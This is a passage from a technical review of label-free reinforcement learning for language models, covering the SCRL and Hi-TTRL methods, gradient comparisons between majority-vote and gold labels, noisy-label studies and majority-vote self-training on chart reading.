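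SCRL can still train on a question when it withholds the positive label. Suppose 32 rollouts split 10-8-6-4-2-1-1. The leading answer's share is 0.31, too low for a positive label. Suppose also that the three rarest answers all get negative labels. Ignoring the small entropy term, each rollout with the two-vote answer gets a reward of −0.06, each with a single-vote answer gets −0.09, and the rest get 0. After GRPO's scaling, these rewards become advantages of −2.0, −3.2 and 0.37 respectively. The update therefore favours rollouts with any of the four most common answers equally, rather than only those with the leading answer.

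If a question has neither a positive nor a negative label, only the entropy term separates the rewards. Taken literally, the formulas would scale up even tiny differences between rewards to full size, pushing the model towards the answer it wrote with the least uncertainty. With five rollouts, a single vote is already a 20% share, so SCRL's settings would never produce a negative label.

### Results, mostly on hard questions

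SCRL's developers trained the model on each benchmark's unlabelled questions, as TTRL does, and updated it using half of the voting rollouts. The table gives single-answer accuracy after training with TTRL and with SCRL. Minerva is a set of physics calculation problems.

| Model and votes | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 32 | 2.6%, 8.4% | 39.4%, 41.5% | 66.9%, 68.2% | 31.6%, 29.5% | 25.0%, 25.7% |
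| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 3.9%, 7.7% | 39.5%, 41.3% | 72.8%, 73.4% | 33.5%, 29.5% | 23.5%, 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 32 | 16.8%, 26.9% | 65.7%, 66.9% | 85.7%, 85.6% | 14.5%, 41.6% | 25.5%, 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 64 | 19.0%, 22.8% | 68.1%, 68.5% | 83.4%, 86.2% | 10.8%, 43.1% | 25.5%, 26.0% |

Most of the 7B model's average gain comes from Minerva, where TTRL became unstable and the table reports TTRL's best score before it declined. Across all five benchmarks, SCRL leads TTRL by an average of 7.7 points with 32 votes and 7.9 with 64. Without Minerva, it leads by 2.8 and 1.9 points. The largest gain on AIME 2025 is ten points, or three questions.

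The 3B model did worse on Minerva with SCRL. *What If Consensus Lies?* suggests that the model lacked the necessary physics knowledge and that differences in rounding and notation split the votes for correct answers. Few questions then passed the thresholds. Strict matching caused the same problem with the Principia formulas.

After Qwen2.5-3B trained on AIME 2025, the share of AMC questions it solved at least once in 16 attempts also fell less with SCRL (from 67.5% to 60.2%) than with TTRL (to 54.2%). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCRL averaged 29.0% on AIME 2024 and AMC, close to RESTRAIN's 28.4% and well above TTRL's 21.2%.

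In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller and less consistent benefit from SCRL across six benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SCRL averaged 35.7% and TTRL 32.7%, but with Qwen3-8B-Base they averaged 38.3% and 38.2%. The group's own method asks the model to check the candidate answers when agreement is low, and skips the question if none passes more than half of its checks. On high-agreement questions, it also trains the model's checking and rewards solutions of varied length. It averaged 42.5% with the 4B model and 44.4% with the 8B model, compared with 45.6% and 50.6% for gold labels.

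### Testing each threshold

Removing one part of SCRL at a time shows that its positive threshold did not work alone. These runs used Qwen2.5-3B with 32 votes.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Positive label for every leading answer | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| No negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| Negative labels for all rare answers, whatever their entropy | 3.6% | 39.3% |
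| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 5.1% | 39.8% |
| TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% |

The version of SCRL without negative labels is the closest to an ordinary agreement threshold, and it scored below TTRL, which has no threshold. In the RESTRAIN experiments, too, the penalty mattered more than discarding questions. On AMC, where the model was more often right, dropping SCRL's positive threshold didn't lower the score.

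The researchers then varied the thresholds themselves, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 64 votes.

| Minimum share | Required lead | Negative labels below | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 22.8% | 67.5% or 68.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 19.0% | 66.6% |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | 18.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 18.8% | 68.8% |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 22.6% | 65.6% |
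| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 22.1% | 66.3% |

On AIME 2025, a higher share threshold and a larger required lead both seem to help, but the two groups of scores differ by only about one question out of 30. On AMC, the strictest lead requirement did worst, which would be consistent with the rule discarding correct labels on easier questions. The paper also gives two different AMC scores for the standard settings. No run required a share above 0.375, so the experiment doesn't test whether requiring a strict majority would be better.

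During training on AMC with Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL's positive labels were more accurate than TTRL's, especially early on. The paper doesn't give overall retention rates, but the proportion of positive labels rose during this training as the model's answers converged. Negative labels were almost always correct, which is easier to achieve because at most one of a question's distinct answers can be right.

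### Low, middle and high agreement

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-TTRL*, studied ordinary TTRL at different levels of agreement. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC with 32 votes per question and 16 rollouts per update. At each step, they sorted questions by the leading answer's share of those 16 rollouts. They used gold labels only to measure the results.

Rollouts were least accurate on questions with less than 25% agreement, and wrong rollouts most often had positive advantages there. These questions also had the largest positive advantages. When the leading answer has three of 16 votes, for example, the formula gives each rollout with that answer an advantage of 2.08. At 75% agreement or more, most rollouts were right and wrong ones almost never had positive advantages, but the advantages were at most 0.58. Low-agreement questions were common at the start of training, and high-agreement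 questions dominated later.

When the same model trained on Minerva with TTRL, its questions also moved from low to high agreement and the majority reward approached 1, but accuracy fell almost to zero. The AMC result therefore depends on the model starting with mostly correct majorities.

### Moving questions towards the middle

R-Zero selects questions with a middle range of agreement. Hi-TTRL, which Xu and colleagues released in August 2026, keeps all the questions and changes how the model answers those outside that range.

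1. The model writes 16 rollouts. If the leading answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes, the update uses these rollouts as they are.
2. If agreement is lower, the program prepares one long hint, the first 512 tokens of a possible solution. The model completes it 16 times, which encourages the rollouts to converge.
3. If agreement is higher, the program prepares four hints of 256 tokens each. The model completes each one four times, which encourages different approaches.
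4. In both of these cases, the program holds a new vote over all 32 rollouts and applies GRPO.

The program chooses each hint from openings written by the model, with a probability proportional to the model's probability for that opening raised to a power α. For low agreement, α is 4, so an opening to which the model assigns twice the probability of another is 16 times as likely to become the hint. For high agreement, α is 0.25 and the ratio is only 1.19. The program can't compute these probabilities for every possible opening, so it approximates them by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point onwards. It keeps each new version with probability min(1, r^(α − 1)), where r is the new version's probability divided by the old one's.

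If 15 of the first 16 rollouts agree, each of the 15 has an advantage of 0.26. If ten of the 16 hinted rollouts then give the same answer, that answer has 25 of 32 votes and the advantage rises to 0.53. The label stays the same, but if it is right, the model has more wrong attempts to compare with the correct ones.

Low-agreement hints are riskier. All 16 completions share an opening, so an early mistake can carry into all of them, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent rollouts. However, Xu and colleagues found that the hints raised rollout accuracy on low-agreement questions when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on Minerva.

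Across five mathematics benchmarks, Hi-TTRL had higher average accuracy than TTRL: 49.7% versus 42.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 43.3% versus 40.6% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and 54.4% versus 52.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base. About half of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes from Minerva, where TTRL had collapsed. Tests on AMC separate the effects of the two kinds of hint.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
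|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| Hints for low agreement only | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Hints for high agreement only | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| Both | 48.1% | 54.5% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, nearly all of the benefit came from adding variety where agreement was already high. Correcting weak majorities alone did not help either model. At least on this benchmark, the lack of signal from near-unanimous questions seems to have been a bigger problem than the extra reinforcement of weak majorities.

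Extra rollouts explain part of Hi-TTRL's improvement. Doubling TTRL's rollouts to 64 for voting and 32 for each update raised the 1.5B model to 46.9% on AMC, below Hi-TTRL's 48.1%. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, doubling them made little difference (36.1% against 36.4%), while Hi-TTRL reached 39.8%. In a run on AIME 2024, Hi-TTRL used 54% more GPU time than standard TTRL.

Aiming for mid-range agreement conflicts with another finding by Yu and colleagues. They sampled 64 rollouts per question and found that answers with five or fewer votes were mostly wrong and those with 45 or more were mostly right, while correctness was hardest to predict in between. Hi-TTRL's target range corresponds to 16 to 48 votes, almost entirely within that uncertain region. For high-agreement questions, the conflict is mostly not a real one, because the hints rarely change a label that already had strong support. A low-agreement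 question that reaches the target range had no such support, and its new label may have gained its votes because the rollouts shared a hint.

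## Measured gradients: when wrong majority labels cancel out

SCRL and Hi-TTRL are designed to correct the training signal one question at a time, but a training step sums the signals from many questions before it updates the model. In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues measured how much wrong majority labels change that sum and found that the errors largely cancel when they are unrelated across questions.

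### The same rollouts under two rewards

A rollout's *gradient* is the direction of change in the model's parameters that most rapidly makes that rollout more likely. GRPO multiplies each gradient by the rollout's advantage and sums the results over the batch. The reward affects only the advantages, so researchers can store the gradients once and compute the update that any reward would have produced. Wilson and colleagues did this in four steps.

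1. The model writes 16 rollouts for each question.
2. A program computes each rollout's gradient and compresses it to 65,536 numbers, which changes the later comparisons by less than 0.004.
3. It scores the rollouts once with gold labels and once with majority labels, and computes both updates.
4. It splits the questions at random into two halves and takes the cosine between an update from one half and an update from the other. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

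Even two gold updates point in different directions if they come from different questions, so the benchmark is how well gold agrees with itself. Let X be the cosine between the majority update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y the cosine between the two gold updates, and Z the cosine between the two majority updates. Then

c = X / √(YZ)

estimates what the cosine between majority and gold would be with unlimited questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, X is 0.399, Y is 0.438 and Z is 0.362, which gives 1.00. The paper's own tables give 1.013 and 1.007 for this model, a discrepancy well inside the margin of error. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1, although a true cosine can't exceed it.

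| Model before training | Questions | Gold with gold | Majority with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

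On all five models, the expected majority and gold updates point in the same direction, within error, though the error is not always small. A cosine of 0.988 is an angle of 9 degrees, but 0.921 is an angle of 23 degrees, so the two updates could still differ in direction on Llama.

Only 34% of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers were right in the first batch of 256 questions. The table covers the 164 questions on which some rollouts were right and others wrong, because gold labels produce no update on the rest. The paper's counts suggest that on nearly all of the other 92, no rollout was right, so majority voting could only reward wrong answers. Including these 92 questions gave a corrected cosine of 0.985, still consistent with 1 within error, but made the majority update much larger and nearly doubled the part of it that pointed away from the gold update.

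Some of the agreement may arise because both rewards penalise responses with no readable answer, which made up a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's first responses. Even a wrong majority label therefore teaches the model to finish with an answer. The paper doesn't separate this effect from better reasoning.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the majority update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it. If the gold update is ten paces north and the majority update is nine paces north and two east, the missing pace is *shrinkage* (β = 0.1) and the two paces east are *misdirection* (R = 0.2). The cosine between the two updates is

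(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²),

or 0.98 in this example. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes what the model learns from a step.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. For B vectors of typical length s, with an average cosine of ρ between pairs, the length of the sum is

s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

If 256 vectors of length 1 have no common direction, ρ is 0 and their sum has length 16. If ρ is only 0.02, the length is about 40. The shared part of the sum grows in proportion to B, while the rest grows only with the square root of B, so the shared part dominates once B is well above 1/ρ, which is 50 in this example.

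For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, ρ between the gold gradients of different questions was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors (the majority gradient minus the gold gradient), ρ was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what a random reward gives. The gold gradients therefore add up across questions, while the errors mostly cancel.

*Coherent errors* push the parameters in a common direction on many questions, so they don't cancel. An error is concentrated, by contrast, when most votes on a single question go to the same wrong answer. For example, a model that misremembers one fact may give the same wrong answer in nine of ten rollouts, but that error need not resemble its errors on other questions. If a model never converts minutes to hours, its errors are coherent even if each question has a different wrong answer and a weak majority.

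If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, misdirection follows

R² = ε × (sₑ²/s₉²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ₉),

where the subscript e refers to the errors and 9 to the gold gradients. The table applies this formula with errors as long as the gold gradients and ρ₉ set to 0.02.

| Wrong labels | Errors | R with 256 questions | R with 2,560 | R with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
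| 10% | Unrelated | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 50% | Unrelated | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | As coherent as gold | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | As coherent as gold | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The error rate still matters in a batch of ordinary size, but only coherent errors leave misdirection that more questions can't remove.

The model can still improve on a question with a wrong label because it also learns from other questions. In the first batch, 76 of the 164 questions had a wrong majority label. By a first-order estimate, the full update from majority labels would still have made right answers more likely on 82% of these 76 questions. Almost all of that estimated increase came from the other questions.

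Wilson and colleagues report that, in batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Their measure of change grows with the square of the step, so the question's share of the step is larger, roughly 3 to 9%.

In other analyses, a wrong label harms training on its own question. In the sharpening account of He and colleagues, for example, training reinforces the error wherever the model's preferred answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* derives an upper bound on a trained model's loss that includes the fraction of questions whose most probable answer is wrong. More rollouts or questions do not reduce that term. However, the bound describes the worst case, and the gradient measurements suggest that the loss in mathematics training can stay well below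 it.

### Random flips and a length rule

The theory predicts that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the gold rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's rollouts in two ways. In one, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about as many based on length, taking the reward from the longest correct rollouts and giving it to the shortest wrong ones.

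| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| 10% flipped by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen rollout | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Answer with the most confident rollouts | 23.3% | 0.975 |

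Random flips don't change the direction of the expected update, because every kind of response is equally likely to be flipped. When 20% of rewards are flipped, a correct rollout gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The gap between them falls from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update is 60% as long. The length rule, by contrast, favours short responses on every question, and its update is 73 degrees away from the gold-label update.

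Majority voting changed few rewards because a rollout that matches neither the majority answer nor the gold answer earns 0 under either label. If a wrong answer beats the right one by four votes to three among 16 rollouts, only those seven rollouts' rewards change. The low rate of changed rewards probably contributes to majority voting's good result here, along with the lack of coherence.

How far an update turns depends on the size of the errors and the direction they share, as well as on their coherence. A separately trained reward model had errors at least as coherent as those of the length rule, yet its update turned only slightly, with a corrected cosine of 0.982.

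*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tests a related prediction in full training runs. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and, with probability p, inverted the test results of every rollout for a question. This multiplies the expected advantages by 1 − 2p. With p at 20%, the average score stayed within a point of clean training, though the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. They drew new errors each time a question came up, so their result doesn't cover a model that repeats the same mistake whenever it sees a question.

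*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) covers systematic checking errors on a simple task. Depending on their pattern, these errors slowed learning, stopped it early or made the model collapse. The overall error rate was a poor predictor of which happened.

### Twenty steps of training

To see whether the match lasts, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with each kind of label. The table compares the two updates during the majority-vote run.

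| Point in training | Shrinkage β | Misdirection R | Angle between the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.06 | 0.43 | 22° |
| Step 10 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 36° |
| Step 20 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 14° |

These angles are for single batches, where errors have not fully cancelled. Step 10 is an unexplained outlier. Gold's self-agreement also fell there, from 0.65 to 0.27, and a run with a different random seed showed the same dip. This may be because more responses had a readable answer by then, which would leave the questions with less of a lesson in common. The share of readable responses later fell, and gold's self-agreement recovered.

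Errors can also add up across steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Nine steps are too few to show how much they would accumulate over a longer run.

Training on majority labels also corrected some answers on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard MATH-500 problems on which the starting model's majority was wrong, 13 (20%) had a correct majority by step 20, compared with 7% when the starting model simply answers again. Only three of 68 correct majorities became wrong. A model that only repeated its original most common answers more often could not make these corrections.

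Even so, training with gold labels led to higher accuracy. On the full MATH-500 set, majority voting over 64 answers scored 0.747 before training. By step 20, it scored 0.772 with majority labels and 0.845 with gold labels. The difference in single-answer accuracy was much smaller, with gains of 23.7 points from majority labels and 26.2 from gold, so majority training mostly made the model better at giving on one try what it could already reach by voting. The step-20 majority-label scores come from a single run because the second saved no checkpoints after step 12. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly close the gap at step 10. Small differences between updates may compound, or the measurements may miss something because they use raw gradients, for example, while the optimizer rescales each parameter's change.

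The runs were also too short to test for collapse. They had 26 steps of 256 questions, or about 6,700 questions, roughly the number after which SRT peaked on DAPO. SRT had made many more updates by then, because each used only 16 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared signal overtook the question-specific part at batch sizes of 37 to 66 questions on three models. SRT's batches were smaller than that, so its individual updates may have had more misdirection. Collapse is an extreme coherent error, because the model is then rewarded for giving the same answer to every question.

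### Frozen labels and current labels

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether labels go out of date. At step 20 of the majority-vote run, they relabelled the model's current rollouts with the untrained model's majority answers.

| Source of the labels | Correct labels | Share of the gold update delivered | Misdirection R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 35% | 98% | 0.24 |
| Untrained model | 33% | 63% | 0.29 |

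The old labels were almost as accurate as the current model's but reproduced much less of the gold update. Wilson and colleagues attribute this difference to the current model's more concentrated votes and recommend labelling with the current model. However, Shafayat and colleagues found that training with stored labels was steadier than with fresh ones and reached comparable accuracy.

Both results can be true because they cover different time scales. The gradient comparison measures one step early in training. Most of the loss it found is shrinkage, which slows learning without misdirecting it, and many optimizers partly compensate by rescaling small updates. The SRT experiment measured whole runs, long enough for fresh labels to get worse as the model collapsed, while stored labels stayed fixed. Fresh labels therefore seem better while the model is still improving, and stored labels seem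 safer once its votes start to drift. The SRT experiment compared accuracy, not gradients, so it doesn't show whether stored labels preserve more of the gold update than fresh ones late in a run.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) takes its majority labels from a second copy of the model, whose parameters lag behind those of the model being trained. The copy catches up quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the labels can improve early on but can't change suddenly later.

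### Wrong labels in longer runs

Training experiments with deliberately wrong labels are less reassuring. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some gold labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, similar to what a majority vote produces when errors concentrate on one answer. With up to 30% of 2,048 labels replaced, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% replaced. However, Llama models got worse on those subjects when 50% or more of the labels were replaced, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

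When Rahman and colleagues used majority votes for every label, only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B gained on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Unlike planted errors, which stay at a fixed rate, majority-vote errors can become more frequent and more alike as the model changes.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that even a small share of wrong labels lowers accuracy. Some earlier studies had reported that models learn nearly as well from wrong labels as from right ones. Zhu and Kang checked one dataset of supposedly wrong labels and found that at least 16% of them were right. After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of right and wrong labels. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8% when all were wrong. Cancellation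 can't help when every label is wrong, because there are no correct labels to offset the errors.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing a perfect filter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 DAPO questions with two kinds of wrong label. The first kind was a string the model would almost never write. No rollout matches it, so all rewards are equal and the question has no effect on training, as if a filter had removed it. The second was a wrong answer taken from the model's own rollouts, which training then rewards. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three others covering science and general knowledge.

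| Wrong labels | No effect: mathematics, other | Rewarded: mathematics, other |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5%, 60.9% | 38.2%, 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7%, 58.0% | 37.0%, 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1%, 57.2% | 35.5%, 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8%, 54.7% | 35.0%, 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2%, 51.8% | 21.7%, 25.8% |

Rewarding the wrong labels was always worse than neutralising them. Between 30% and 70%, the difference in mathematics was under two points, which fits the idea that most errors cancel, but the difference of 5 to 8 points on the other benchmarks does not fit it. The 6-point difference at 10% is hard to reconcile with the smaller ones below it, so variation between runs may be large.

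With only 800 questions, the model trained on each one repeatedly, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when this happens. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with half the labels wrong. At first, majority answers improved about as fast on the mislabelled questions as on the others, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the shared parameters. Later, the mislabelled questions fell behind.

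### What cancellation implies for thresholds

Wilson and colleagues did not test an agreement threshold, so the following is an inference from their formula. A threshold lowers the error rate, but it also removes correct labels whose combined signal would have outweighed the remaining errors. If the errors would have cancelled anyway, the threshold may discard correct labels without any benefit.

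Example B, the invented mixed set, shows how this could work. Suppose a developer samples 1,400 questions per update, keeps those that pass the threshold, and trains on fresh rollouts. The table uses the earlier assumptions about gradient length and coherence.

| Threshold | Questions kept | Wrong labels | R if errors are unrelated | R if errors are as coherent as gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 1,222 | 18% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
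| Three of five | 1,000 | 19% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Four of five | 650 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Five of five | 256 | 9% | 0.12 | 0.14 |

When errors are unrelated, the loosest rule gives the least misdirection, even though twice as many of its labels are wrong as under unanimity. The strictest rule does best when errors are coherent. The best threshold can therefore differ even when retention rates and label accuracies are the same, because neither measures whether the errors are coherent.

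The number of votes doesn't show whether errors are coherent across questions either, because it measures agreement within one question. Coherent errors can have any vote share, and after a collapse they are unanimous and pass every threshold. A developer with a few hundred gold labels could estimate coherence by comparing gradients, as this study did. The measured errors were nearly unrelated, but all came from mathematics. Errors may be more coherent on tasks where a model makes the same kind of mistake throughout, as can happen in chart reading.

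The effect of discarding data also depends on when the threshold is applied. Applying it at each training step shrinks the batch, so errors cancel less within it. Applying it once, before training, can leave the batch size unchanged, but the model then trains more often on the remaining questions, including any with wrong labels. Replacing the discarded questions with new ones avoids both problems but requires more sampling.

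Even in the gold-label run, a fixed threshold would have become less selective. Over 26 steps, the average vote share rose from 38% to 55%, while the accuracy of majority answers rose only from 34% to 37%.

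## Chart reading: training on agreement where the majority is often wrong

A model that misreads one scatter plot will probably misread others in the same way, so charts are a likely source of coherent errors. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) trained a model on its own majority answers about charts, and its majority answers became less accurate in all five runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on stored labels, without the rewards or repeated relabelling of TTRL and SRT.

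### Eight drawings of the same data

Khanbayov and Kurban's program, RENDEQ, generates data, a question about the data and the exact answer. It then draws the data in eight styles that differ in colours, fonts, gridlines, plotting library and other details. None of these changes affects the answer, so a model that answers differently for two drawings must have misread at least one. The charts come in seven types, and the questions ask for values, comparisons, extremes, trends and simple arithmetic.

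The model answers once for each of the eight drawings, without random sampling, and a vote over those answers determines the result. If the answers are numbers, the result is their median, and agreement is the fraction of answers within 5% of it. On 1,050 questions, this vote raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, from 64.4% to 70.1%. When the vote instead used eight sampled answers to a single drawing, accuracy stayed at 64.4%.

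To measure how well agreement predicts correctness, Khanbayov and Kurban used AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right has higher agreement than one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 means agreement carries no information about correctness, and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B both scored 0.86, and InternVL2-8B scored 0.91. These scores are high partly because a question counts as right only if more than half of its eight answers are right, so one with four or fewer matching answers almost always counts as wrong.

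### Five fine-tuning runs

Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 250 bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts. They used the answer with the most votes as the label, with no agreement threshold, and held out 100 pie and log-axis charts. Of the five runs, three used the same charts with different random seeds and two used newly generated charts. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

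| Run | Training types, one answer | Training types, vote of eight | Held-out types, one answer | Held-out types, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, seed 1 | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| First set, seed 2 | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| First set, seed 3 | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Second set | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Third set | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

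Scatter plots, where the majority was most often wrong, are the only chart type with separate before-and-after figures. Before training, single answers about them were right 20% to 32% of the time, depending on the set. After training, accuracy was roughly unchanged in the three runs on the first set but fell to between 0% and 6% on the other two sets.

In every run, the majority vote lost more accuracy than single answers did. Voting had helped before training because some errors changed from one drawing to the next. Its larger loss suggests the model had begun to repeat the same error across drawings. Khanbayov and Kurban report that agreement on held-out charts rose in every run, which is consistent with growing confidence in wrong answers. But their detailed figures are for AUROC, which compares agreement on right and wrong answers without showing how high it was on either.

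The paper reports no matching run on gold labels, so some of the damage may come from fine-tuning on 250 short answers, regardless of the labels. Kaya and colleagues had earlier reported gains on nine benchmarks from training on majority answers about altered natural images, but they used different models and combined answers differently.

### When agreement guarantees a right answer

Khanbayov and Kurban prove a condition under which high agreement rules out a wrong majority. Let p be the probability of the right answer across all possible drawings and π the probability of the model's most likely answer. Suppose no single wrong answer has more than 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. If the most likely answer is wrong, then

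π ≤ (1 − p)/L ≤ 1/L.

So if π is above 1/L, the most likely answer must be right. When L is 2, a wrong answer can have a probability of at most one half, so any answer with a higher probability must be correct. When L is 1, all the errors may fall on one answer, and no level of agreement guarantees that the majority is right.

The proof assumes that the answers to different drawings are independent samples from one distribution with a single most likely answer. It also requires L, which a developer can measure only with gold answers. The proof applies to π, and the observed vote share tends to be higher than π. For example, if four answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the leading share among eight votes averages about 0.54.

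On questions where the leading answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B. These medians imply thresholds of 75% and 67%, respectively. But these thresholds don't cover questions with a lower L, and L was exactly 1 on 27% to 31% of the questions with a wrong leading answer.

The theorem applies to a fixed model, and Khanbayov and Kurban extend it to training by argument. They expect imitating the majority to sharpen the model's existing preferences, right or wrong, as He and colleagues also describe. Imitation also removes scattered errors, which lowers L and raises the agreement needed for a guarantee.

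The majority vote became less accurate, so some right answers must have lost their lead, which sharpening alone can't explain. Either training on some charts changed the model's answers to others, as would happen if its errors were coherent, or fine-tuning damaged its chart reading more generally.

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found that the effect of training similarly depended on the starting majority in mathematics and science. They gave a frozen copy of a model one of the model's solutions that reached the majority answer, then trained the model to match the copy's word-by-word probabilities. Accuracy rose most on questions where the majority was right but had weak support, hardly changed where agreement was already near its maximum, and fell where the model was confidently wrong.

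### Why a stricter threshold leaves the worst labels

Khanbayov and Kurban's counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B make it possible to calculate what a threshold would have done to the full set of 1,050 questions.

| Matching answers required | Retention rate | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five of eight | 82% | 78% |
| Six of eight | 72% | 83% |
| Seven of eight | 61% | 87% |
| Eight of eight | 41% | 90% |

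A stricter threshold improves the labels on average, but about 41 of the 430 unanimous answers are still wrong, and wrong labels are spread unevenly across chart types. On questions without numerical answers, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had 215 wrong majorities, 150 of them on scatter plots. The set contains only 150 scatter plots, so the model's majority was apparently wrong on every one. No threshold can produce a correct label for any of them. A strict threshold would discard the scatter plots on which the model's answers varied more and keep those it misread most consistently.

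Drawing the chart more times wouldn't help either, because voting can't remove a misreading that appears in every version, only one that changes with the style. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked the models for the values needed to reach each answer, at least one value was wrong on about 80% of questions. They didn't train on a filtered set, so removing most of the wrong labels might still have reduced the loss of accuracy.

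### Warning signs that need no gold labels

The simplest check is the *render-flip rate*, the fraction of questions on which the eight answers are not all the same. It was lowest for line charts (0.32) and highest for grouped bars (0.87), and its correlation with accuracy across the seven chart types was −0.69. A developer could use it to choose which chart types to inspect by hand. But a chart type that the model always misreads in the same way would have a low render-flip rate, so the developer could overlook it.

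The choice of what to vary matters more than the number of things varied. Agreement across drawings predicted correctness better than agreement across repeated samples from one drawing, by 0.06 to 0.16 in AUROC. The plotting library had by far the largest effect. Two drawings led to different answers 46% of the time when they came from different libraries, compared with 36% when they came from the same one.

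A software fault confirmed how much this choice affects the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, a space in a folder name stopped one of the two libraries from working, and the program silently drew every chart with the other. Agreement was then a worse predictor of correctness than the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. After the repair, agreement was the better predictor for two models and about as good for the third.

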